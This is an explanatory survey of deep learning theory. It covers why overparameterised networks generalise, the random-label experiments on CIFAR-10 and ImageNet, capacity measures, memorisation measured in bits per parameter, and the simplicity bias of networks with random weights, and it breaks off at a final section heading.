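# What deep networks can represent and which functions gradient-based training selects

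## Capacity, training and generalisation

A deep neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. For a given architecture, meaning the number of layers, their width and the pattern of connections, the parameters determine which function the network computes.

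Training adjusts a network's parameters using examples. In supervised learning, which most of the theory covers, each example pairs an input with the correct label. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing the direction in which it falls fastest and moving all the parameters a small step that way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation than using all of them. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. The starting parameters are random, so two runs on the same data usually end with different parameters.

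The purpose of training is low error on inputs outside the training data. Researchers estimate that error with a test set, which contains examples from the same source that are not used in training. The generalisation gap is the difference between error on new data and error on the training data. A network with a small gap can still perform badly. For example, a network that guesses at random among ten classes has an error of 90% on both training data and new data, so its gap is zero.

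Many of the networks in this literature are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points out that large language models are often an exception. Overparameterised networks often generalise well, although older statistical advice was to avoid such models because a model flexible enough to fit anything will also fit chance patterns in its sample.

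### Counting the functions that fit

If a network's inputs are strings of seven zeros and ones, there are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs. A yes/no function gives each input one of two labels, so there are 2^128 such functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses this toy problem to study a network with ten layers, each 40 units wide, which can represent each of these functions under some setting of its parameters.

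A far smaller network would do. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels whatever on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For all 128 strings that comes to 263 weights. The construction is short:

1. Use d weights to project every input onto a line, in a direction that sends no two inputs to the same point, and sort the inputs by position.
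2. Give each of n hidden units a threshold, so that the first unit switches on just before the first input, the second just before the second input, and so on. This takes n more weights. The first input now activates only the first unit, the second input only the first two.
3. Set the n output weights in order. The first makes the first label come out right. The second corrects the second label without disturbing the first, and the process runs on to the end.

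Now suppose that someone labels 64 of the 128 strings. A function fits this training data if it gives the right answer on those 64, and it may do anything on the other 64. So of the 2^128 functions the architecture can represent, 2^64 fit the data, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A training run returns one function, called the selected function.

If the function were chosen uniformly from the 2^64 that fit, its expected accuracy on the 64 unlabelled strings would be 50%, no better than guessing, because exactly half of the fitting functions give "yes" for any such string and half give "no". Only about one fitting function in 26,000 gets 48 or more of them right. This holds even if the true rule is as simple as "always yes" and all 64 labels agree with it. The labels carry no information about the remaining strings unless the learner has an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some fitting functions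 over others.

Trained networks are biased towards simple functions. When Mingard and colleagues trained their network to zero error on 64 strings, it did much better than chance on the other 64 if the target rule was simple, meaning that its list of 128 outputs compresses well. It did poorly on very complex targets. Training from 1,000 random starting points produced many different functions, but they were not a uniform sample of the 2^64 that fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues trace this preference to the functions that random weights tend to produce before any training. Averaged over all 2^128 possible targets, every learner performs at chance on the strings it has no labels for, so an advantage on simple rules has to come with a disadvantage on others.

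### VC dimension and the logic of a capacity bound

Classical learning theory mainly studies the set of functions a learner can return, rather than how the learner chooses among them. Its central quantity is capacity, which is how much a network can fit under some setting of its weights. Capacity can be measured in bits of stored label information, but most classical theorems use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

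A class of yes/no functions shatters a set of points if, for every labelling of those points, some function in the class produces it. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side shatter three points at the corners of a triangle but cannot shatter any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. The class of all yes/no functions on seven-bit strings shatters all 128 inputs, so its VC dimension is 128.

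The number of parameters is an unreliable guide to VC dimension. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the standard counterexample, the sine curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter α and an infinite VC dimension. For ReLU networks, VC dimension does grow with the number of parameters. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and Liaw, 2017) proves that a network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order W·L·log W, and shows that some networks come close to this bound. A network with a million weights can thus have a VC dimension far larger than many training sets.

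What capacity has to do with generalisation is easiest to see for a finite class. Take one function whose true error rate is above ε. The chance that it nevertheless labels m independent random examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). If the class holds |H| functions, the chance that any bad one among them survives is at most |H| times that number. Set the product equal to a small probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that fits the training data has

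true error ≤ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 64 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees an error of at most 15.5% for a class of 1,024 functions on seven-bit strings. For the full class of 2^128 functions, the same formula gives 143%, which guarantees nothing because error can't exceed 100%. VC dimension extends this reasoning to infinite classes, where counting functions is impossible.

The guarantee for the small class holds whatever the true rule is and however the learner picks among the functions that fit. A guarantee this strong requires low capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues state the underlying theorem: a class has finite capacity if and only if, with enough data, training error is close to true error for all its functions at once, under every possible source of data. High capacity removes the guarantee but doesn't imply a large gap, because the guarantee covers the worst case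 and a particular learner on a particular kind of data may be nowhere near it. For example, suppose a network can represent all 2^128 functions and returns "always yes" after 64 "yes" labels from an always-yes rule. Its gap is exactly zero, while the formula still gives 143%.

Mingard and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two readings. They labelled 100 of the 128 strings and discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit, using a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, then raised the limit. Once the limit passed the complexity of the target rule, the error of a learner that chose uniformly among the functions fitting the labels grew linearly. Their standard network strongly prefers simple functions by the same measure, a preference that suited the target, and its error hardly changed.

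Low capacity is also a problem, because a small class of functions may not contain a good one. Training error will then be close to test error, but both will be high. Textbooks therefore recommended intermediate capacity and treated zero training error as a warning sign.

### The random-label experiment

By the mid-2010s there was an obvious way to reconcile deep networks with this theory. SGD might reach only a small part of the enormous set of functions that the architecture can represent. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) later formalised this distinction. It defines representational capacity as the set of functions available under some parameters, and effective capacity as the set that a given training procedure can reach on some dataset. If a network's effective capacity were low, the classical bounds would apply to that smaller set and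 the puzzle would be resolved.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2016 with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. They made a copy in which each training image had a label drawn at random from the ten and kept throughout training. They trained the same architectures on both versions with the same SGD settings, including the learning rate schedule, and without the usual measures against overfitting. In the copy, one image's label is no evidence about another's, so a network can reach a low training error only by memorisation, which means storing information about particular examples that does not help on new ones.

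| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% / 85.75% | 100.0% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% / 52.39% | 100.0% / 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

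The Inception network fits both the true and the random labels perfectly. Changing only the labels raises its generalisation gap from 14 points to 90, because test accuracy after training on random labels is at chance, 10%. Training on random labels takes longer only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues concluded that whatever makes it easy for SGD to find a fit cannot be what makes the fit generalise, because SGD also fits random labels easily and those fits do not generalise.

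The result held in several variations. The networks also fitted the training set when the experimenters replaced the images with random noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training set and 0.11% on the test set. When only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as that fraction increased. So a network can fit noisy labels exactly and still learn the pattern in the rest. Fitting every training example exactly, including the noisy ones, is called interpolation.

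They also tested whether explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate measures to restrain a model, accounts for good generalisation, and found that it helps but is not necessary. Random cropping of the images and weight decay, which penalises large weights, together raised Inception's test accuracy on real CIFAR-10 labels from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, the full set of regularisers raised accuracy by 18 points. But networks trained without any regularisers still performed far above chance, and the ImageNet network could fit 91.18% of the random labels even with weight decay and dropout (the random silencing of units). However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10. Arpit and colleagues then showed that this was not an isolated case, because well-tuned regularisation, particularly dropout, can make noise harder to fit without reducing performance on real data.

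### What the experiment rules out

The two training runs share an architecture, a parameter count, an optimiser and its settings. They differ in the labels, and only one of the trained networks generalises. So no quantity with the same value in both runs can by itself explain why that network generalises. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), which republished the work, presents this as a test for any proposed measure of generalisation.

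VC dimension cannot distinguish true labels from random ones, because it is a property of the class of functions and does not depend on the labels. Rademacher complexity has the same problem, since it depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. To compute it, give every training input a random label of +1 or −1, find the function in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average the agreement over many random labellings. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding bound, which is that true error is at most the training error plus the Rademacher complexity plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. For a class that can fit any random labels, the complexity is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%. The random-label experiment comes close to measuring this complexity directly,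 but with ten classes instead of two. Uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one example changes, also cannot distinguish true labels from random ones, because it is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on how the labels were produced.

The argument from effective capacity also fails. SGD reached functions that fit arbitrary labels, so the set of functions it can reach is not small in the sense that classical theory requires. Arpit and colleagues concluded that no notion of capacity that ignores the dataset was likely to explain generalisation.

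The experiment leaves open whether deep networks can generalise; as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the failure is in bounds that depend only on the architecture. Bounds that depend on the data, for instance on how wide a margin separates the classes, remain possible, a reservation that Sterkenburg and colleagues credit to the statistician Mikhail Belkin. Zhang and colleagues kept the learner fixed and changed only the labels, and generalisation disappeared. It also disappears in the seven-bit example, where the labels are very orderly but the learner has no preferences and chooses uniformly among the functions that fit. Generalisation must therefore depend on a match between the learner's preferences and the structure of the data.

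Networks that fit the same training data can still learn different functions, as a recent repeat of the random-label experiment shows. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and another 20 on one fixed set of random labels, varying only the starting weights within each group. Within each group, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, the networks trained on true labels still largely agreed. Those trained on random labels grew more confident while contradicting one another, so the answer on a new image depended on the random starting weights. Attri and Guth suggest that networks use no inductive bias at all when they memorise, which seems a little strong because their random-label networks disagreed somewhat less than 20 independent guessers would have. Disagreement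 came close to that level only when they replaced the images with random pixels.

A network that performs well on real labels may still have stored information about individual examples. Becker and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, on the correct ImageNet labels. They attached a single extra layer that learned to predict a random label for each training image from the network's internal representation, without influencing that representation. By the end of training, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The same layer could not fit the random labels when attached to an untrained network, so the example-specific information came from training on the real task. When they penalised the network for making such predictions possible, test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. The penalty lowered test accuracy for a different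 architecture trained on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, so reduced memorisation did not reliably come with better generalisation.

The most serious challenge to the original reading is that the theory was never as helpless as the title of the 2016 paper implies. Wilson argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." Part of the case is that the behaviour is not special to deep networks. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, also fits CIFAR-10 with partly random labels exactly and degrades gradually as their share goes up. The other part is a family of bounds that weight functions unequally. Before seeing the data, assign each function h a probability P(h). For n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

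true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The formula now uses the probability of the selected function instead of the size of the class. In the seven-bit problem, with 64 examples and δ = 0.05, suppose "always yes" has probability 1/16. If training returns it with no errors on the examples, the bound on its error rate is 21%. For a function in the same unrestricted class with probability 2^−128, also with no training errors, the bound is 85%, which is higher than the 50% error rate expected from tossing a coin.

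For real networks, one can obtain P(h) from compression by treating a trained network that fits into a small file as probable. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the test error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence. The closely related PAC-Bayes bounds are informative for networks trained on real handwritten digits and uninformative for networks trained on noisy ones. The 2021 paper called for exactly this distinction but discussed PAC-Bayes in only one sentence.

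Wilson has the stronger argument on whether existing theory can tell the two cases apart. But these bounds apply only after training. They show that a network that fits the data and compresses well will probably generalise. They do not explain why SGD, which can reach functions of every kind, finds a compressible one when the labels are real. Philosophers also dispute whether calling such functions simple explains anything. Wilson offers some clues about why larger networks compress better after training than smaller ones, but calls the question open.

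## How many bits a network can store

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which take little storage. Specifying one label out of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits. The smallest network in the experiment had 1.2 million parameters and fitted nearly all the labels, so it stored about 0.14 bits per parameter. It may have been able to store far more. Finding the limit requires adding data until the network can no longer store all of it, then measuring how many bits it has stored.

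### Measuring capacity with random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, did this for language models. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a string gives the probability p of the whole string, and a compressor that uses the model can encode the string in about −log₂ p bits. A shorter code means the model holds more information about the string. With English text, some of that information would be general knowledge of English. Morris and colleagues therefore trained models on random strings, whose tokens are drawn independently and uniformly. One such string doesn't help predict another, so a model can shorten their codes only by memorising the strings.

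The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw n random strings. With 2,048 possible tokens and 64 tokens per string, each token takes 11 bits and each string 704. No code can do better on average without information about the particular strings.
2. Train a new network on these strings for a long time. Morris and colleagues used a million steps.
3. Work out the code length of each string under the trained network and subtract it from 704. If the network gives every correct token a probability of one half, the code is 64 bits long and the saving is 640 bits.
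4. Add up the savings over all n strings.
5. Repeat with larger values of n. At first the total rises in step with n, because the network stores almost every string in full. Eventually it stops rising, and the highest total is the capacity.

Suppose a network with a million parameters has a capacity of 3.6 million bits. It can completely store about 5,100 strings of 704 bits each. If the dataset contains 20,000 such strings, the network still stores about 3.6 million bits in total, an average of 180 bits per string.

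Morris and colleagues applied the procedure to small versions of GPT-2, an early language model that uses the transformer architecture, as nearly all current ones do. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. The version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the 3.6 figure.

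The networks stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter when they used 16-bit numbers and 3.83 when they used 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision raised the amount stored by only 9%, so most of the extra bits held no information about the data.

### Memorisation in ordinary text

A network can encode a sentence of ordinary text in fewer bits either because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned how the language works. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. They measure memorisation of an example as the bits that the trained network saves beyond those the reference model saves.

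They then trained networks on text datasets of increasing size. Memorisation of particular examples rose until it reached a ceiling set by the network's capacity, as with random strings. With still more text it fell, whereas in the idealised picture for random strings the total levels off. A network that learns patterns shared by many sentences has less need to store each one.

Loss on new text, by contrast, peaked at about the point where the information in the dataset began to exceed the network's capacity, then fell as the dataset grew further. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network which can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, though the cause of such peaks is a broader question. To find where the dataset exceeded capacity, they measured the text in bits using the reference model's compression rate, because file size would have given the wrong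 point.

### Why estimates range from 0.8 to 4 bits

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) reported an earlier, lower figure, which they got by measuring how much factual knowledge networks store. They invented people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and wrote these facts out as short English biographies. A person's attributes, including a choice of pronoun, carry 47.6 bits. With ten million people, each name adds 4 more, because the generator can produce 160 million names. Ten million biographies therefore contain about 516 million bits of knowledge. The network gets no credit for predicting phrases such as "was born on", which contain no information about the person.

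When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Networks recalled the data almost perfectly when it contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter. At that ratio, storing the ten million biographies takes about 290 million parameters. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce storage, which is consistent with the small effect of precision on random strings. Rounding them to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

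Training time has a large effect. With 100 presentations of each fact instead of 1,000, Allen-Zhu and Li's figure fell to about 1 bit. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, followed the effect over longer runs on random strings. An adapter is a small set of new weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. The common type, LoRA, changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices to it, and their shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank. Tan and colleagues attached adapters to a language model with 2.2 million parameters, and for comparison also trained the whole model:

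| What is trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | After 64,000 | After 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |

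The last doubling of training time still raised the measured number of stored bits by 2 to 7%. More data made little difference. After 128,000 steps on datasets of 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 million bits, a rank-16 adapter stored 620,000, 620,000 and 653,000 bits, respectively.

The table also shows that how much an adapter stores depends on where its parameters are. At nearly equal size, an adapter on the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, stores about 50% more than one on the attention layers, which move information between positions. Storage also depends on the frozen part of the network. When Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to an untrained network, it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's outputs were too small to produce confident predictions. After they added a single trainable number that multiplies the outputs, the same adapter stored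 3.23 bits per parameter.

The lowest estimate, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). Their transformers had between about 5,500 and 21,000 parameters and learned to attach one random label, out of 115, to each random input of four tokens. Each label takes 6.8 bits, and no rule can compress them, so n labels take 6.8n bits to store, which Song and Ye call the dataset complexity. They trained with dropout and strong weight decay, and stopped once the loss had gone 100 epochs without improving. These settings probably explain much of the low figure, since Arpit and colleagues had found that dropout makes noise harder to fit. But they suited Song and Ye's purpose, which was to compare how fast the same networks memorise and generalise. Song and Ye warn that the figure is not an upper bound for the architecture.

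The evidence suggests that training time does not fully explain the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They presented each fact up to 40,000 times and tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier work had, but still obtained only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for datasets of 1,560 facts or more.

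Basareh and colleagues required a network to recall every fact correctly, whereas Morris and colleagues gave credit for partial storage, a difference that matters near the limit. Tan and colleagues measured 1.91 bits per parameter when a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, stored 93% of a dataset. When they doubled the dataset, the figure rose to 2.22, but the adapter stored only 54% of the data. It is unclear how much of the gap between facts and random strings this difference in scoring explains, because the tasks also differ in how many tokens the network has to predict for each input.

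### How few parameters are enough in theory

Mathematicians have also asked how small a network can be and still fit any labels on n inputs. The construction of Zhang and colleagues needs 2n + d parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that √n parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the inputs are not too close together. For a million inputs √n is 1,000, although the constants in the proof make the actual network much larger.

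Their network works like a lookup table packed into a few enormous numbers:

1. The first layers project the inputs onto a line and stretch it until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart. Rounding down then gives every input its own whole number.
2. The designer sorts the points and cuts them into roughly √n groups of roughly √n points. For each group, one long binary number lists the whole numbers of its points, end to end, and another lists their labels in the same order. These long numbers go into the weights.
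3. Given an input, the network finds its group and retrieves the two long numbers. Successive layers read one block of digits at a time until a block matches the input, and the network outputs the label in the corresponding place.

Using fewer parameters requires more precision in each. There are about √n weights, and each needs about √n bits, so the total is still about n bits. The total can't be much lower. If a fixed architecture has W weights of B bits each, the weights have 2^(WB) possible settings. There are 2^n ways to attach yes/no labels to n inputs, so W·B must be at least n. With 16-bit weights, a million arbitrary labels need at least 62,500 parameters. Vardi and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, networks can use any number of parameters between about √n and about n, with more bits in each when there are fewer.

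Later theorems extend the result. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that about √n parameters are sufficient and necessary for a transformer to attach a label to each of n sequences, almost regardless of how long the sequences are. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, showed that the requirement is on the product of width and depth, which has to be about √n, so the network need not be extremely narrow and deep. Their lower bounds also show that if inputs may be exponentially close together, the number of parameters must again grow in proportion to n.

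Vardi and colleagues left open whether gradient descent can find solutions of this kind. Morris and colleagues' measurements suggest that ordinary training does not come close to finding them, because a network that used its weights as long strings of digits would have gained far more than the measured 0.3 bits per parameter from the move to 32-bit numbers.

The one-layer transformers of Basareh and colleagues stored about 2.2 bits per parameter when memorising 49,920 facts, but they appear to exceed the theorems' limits if the embedding table is left out of the count. This table gives each subject and object its own trainable list of numbers, and it made up 99% of all parameters at this size. The width needed to memorise N facts grew only with the logarithm of N, and the number of parameters in the transformer layer itself grew with the square of that logarithm. A layer with 4,617 parameters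 was enough for the 49,920 facts, which contain about 700,000 bits. That is about 150 bits for every parameter in the layer, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so the rest must be stored elsewhere, presumably in the embedding table.

### An 8-billion-parameter model and its training text

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they estimate take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is about 1/2,000 of the size of the text. This calculation extrapolates from measurements on far smaller networks, but even if it is off by a factor of two or three, the model's capacity is still a small fraction of the size of the text.

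Seven terabytes is a low figure for 15 trillion tokens of plain text, since it allows less than half a byte per token. An English token averages about four characters, so the text would take up nearer 60 terabytes. Neither figure measures the information in the text. A text file uses eight bits for each letter, however predictable the letter is. After "the capital of France is", the word "Paris" takes up five bytes on disk, but a good language model could be used to encode it in almost none. Web text also contains repeated pages, which make the file larger without adding information.

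Even so, the model cannot have stored all its training text word for word. Its total capacity is 0.002 bits per token of that text, while good language models need a few bits to encode a typical token.

The comparison is much more favourable for facts, because the same fact can appear in many sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain 20.5 billion words in total, which would fill more than 100 gigabytes. They believe these words hold less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store all of it. It is less certain that training would make the model do so. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were random "junk" and each useful fact appeared 100 times, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of 20.

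Tests of real models also suggest that facts take up parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, to 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although reasoning ability at a given size has improved quickly. Li takes a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from the earlier work rather than measuring it, so the result supports the idea that facts take up parameters more than it supports any particular number of bits per parameter.

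### A maximum over datasets

Morris and colleagues formally define the capacity of a training procedure as the largest amount of information that the procedure leaves in the network, across all possible datasets. Other weight settings could hold more, as the theorems prove, and better training might find some of them. The measured figures are therefore lower bounds on what the architecture can store.

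A network stores the most when trained on random data, because memorizing the examples is the only way to reduce its loss. On data with a pattern, the same network may store very little about individual examples, and its capacity doesn't indicate how much. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters, which at 2 bits per parameter could hold over 4 million bits, on 2,000 three-digit addition problems. After supervised training, the model was about 95% accurate on new problems, and the adapter held only about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 examples. When they instead rewarded the model for correct answers it had produced itself, it reached about the same accuracy and the adapter held about 57 such bits.

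## Which functions random weights produce

Trained networks tend to learn simple functions partly because of properties they have before training. The outputs of a network with random weights on all 128 strings of the seven-bit problem define one of 2^128 possible functions. When the weights are redrawn many times, some functions appear far more often than others. The probability of getting a function f this way is P(f), and the distribution P is the prior over functions.

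*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the parameter-function map, which links each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. In a ReLU network, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes no output, and neither does swapping two units together with their connections. Small changes to the weights also tend to leave yes/no answers unchanged. Some functions have far more settings than others, so weights drawn uniformly at random produce those functions more often.

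A single unit with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the unit answers "yes" (1) when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and "no" (0) otherwise, and both weights come independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Only the signs of the weights and their relative size matter:

| Weights | Answers to 00, 01, 10, 11 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0000 | 1/4 |
| Both positive | 0111 | 1/4 |
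| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | 0011 | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | 0010 | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₂ larger in size | 0101 | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₁ larger in size | 0100 | 1/8 |

The unit can produce six functions, and "always no" is twice as likely as "copy the first input". The number of "yes" answers is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/4. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) recounts an earlier theorem that each possible number of "yes" answers is equally likely, however many inputs the unit has. With seven inputs, a single unit of this kind computes "always no" with probability 1/128, compared with about 3 × 10^−39 for a uniform draw from all 2^128 functions.

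### An upper limit on the probability of complex functions

Connecting a function's probability with its simplicity requires a measure of simplicity, such as Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the function's list of outputs. No procedure can compute this length in general, so researchers use a compression method as a proxy. The Lempel-Ziv method reads the list from one end and adds an entry to a dictionary whenever it meets a new pattern. For the seven-bit functions, Mingard and colleagues count the entries reading forwards and backwards, take the average and multiply it by log₂ 128, which is 7. This proxy, written K(f) below, has its lowest value, 7, for the two constant functions.

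Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the prior obeys

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

where a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. They took the bound from earlier work on other maps, such as the one from RNA sequences to folded shapes. The reasoning behind it is roughly as follows:

1. List all the functions from most to least probable. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/P functions can have a probability of P or more.
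2. A function with probability P is therefore among the first 1/P on the list, and about log₂(1/P) bits are enough to state its position.
3. A program that contains a description of the architecture and of the distribution of the weights could, in principle, work out the whole list. Given the position, it could then print the function.
4. So the function's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about log₂(1/P) plus a constant c for the description of the network. Rearranged, P is at most about 2^(−K+c).

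The constants a and b allow for the difference between the compressor's estimate and the true Kolmogorov complexity. The argument holds only if the network takes far fewer bits to describe than a typical function does, which is true when the inputs are long. But a typical function of seven input bits takes only about 128 bits to describe, so for the small networks in these studies the support has to come from experiments.

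Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that the bound does not prove that any map is biased. A prior that gave all 2^128 functions the same probability would satisfy it. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. In an example from Mingard and colleagues with five input bits, the function whose 32 outputs are 1001 repeated eight times never appeared in 10^8 random draws. The bound concerns random weights, and whether it is informative about trained networks depends on the data and the optimiser.

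### Measuring the prior

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior by drawing a network's weights at random up to 10^10 times and counting how often each function appeared. The network had seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each. Many functions recurred, although the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than one in 10^18 if all functions had been equally likely. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r). By that formula, the most common function appears in about 1.1% of draws and the thousandth in about one draw in 89,000. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Functions that were simpler by other measures, such as the length of their shortest Boolean formula, also tended to be more probable.

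If the formula held for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude. That figure is mostly extrapolation, because 10^10 draws can only be used to estimate probabilities down to about 10^−10.

With ReLU units, the distribution from which the weights were drawn made very little difference to the prior over functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues believed that this prior is the main reason deep networks generalise. Testing that would mean changing the prior while leaving the rest alone and seeing whether generalisation changes too, which is hard to do when changing the weight distribution barely affects the prior.

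### Weakening the bias

Mingard and colleagues got around this in their 2025 study by replacing ReLU with tanh, a smooth function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. They kept the seven-bit inputs and the ten-layer network, and varied σ_w, the scale of the random initial weights, from 1 to 8. When the weights are small, two similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers, but when the weights are large, in what physicists call the chaotic regime, small differences grow from layer to layer until the outputs for two similar inputs are almost unrelated.

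Mingard and colleagues sampled 10^8 sets of random weights and found that at a weight scale of σ_w = 1, the prior over functions resembles that of a ReLU network, and that the bias towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity weakens as σ_w rises. They also proved that in the limit of infinite depth, width and weight scale, the bias disappears and every function is equally likely. So not every deep network with random weights tends to produce simple functions.

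At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions are still an estimated 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this bias is not strong enough to make up for how few simple functions there are.

The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, since every extra bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions. The probability that random weights produce some function of complexity K, written P(K), is the number of such functions times the typical probability P(f) of each one. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and P(K) is flat. If P(f) falls more slowly, as 2^(−αK) with α below 1, then P(K) grows as 2^((1−α)K). For example, if α = 0.8 and two functions differ in complexity by 50 bits, the more complex one is 2^40 (about a trillion) times less probable. But there are 2^50 times as many functions at the higher complexity, so random weights are 2^10 = 1,024 times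 more likely to produce some function of that complexity.

In the measurements, P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and strongly skewed towards complex functions at σ_w = 8. Given the estimate of 10^25, each of the simplest functions would have a probability of around 3 × 10^−14, so 10^8 draws would be unlikely to include one.

### From random weights to trained networks

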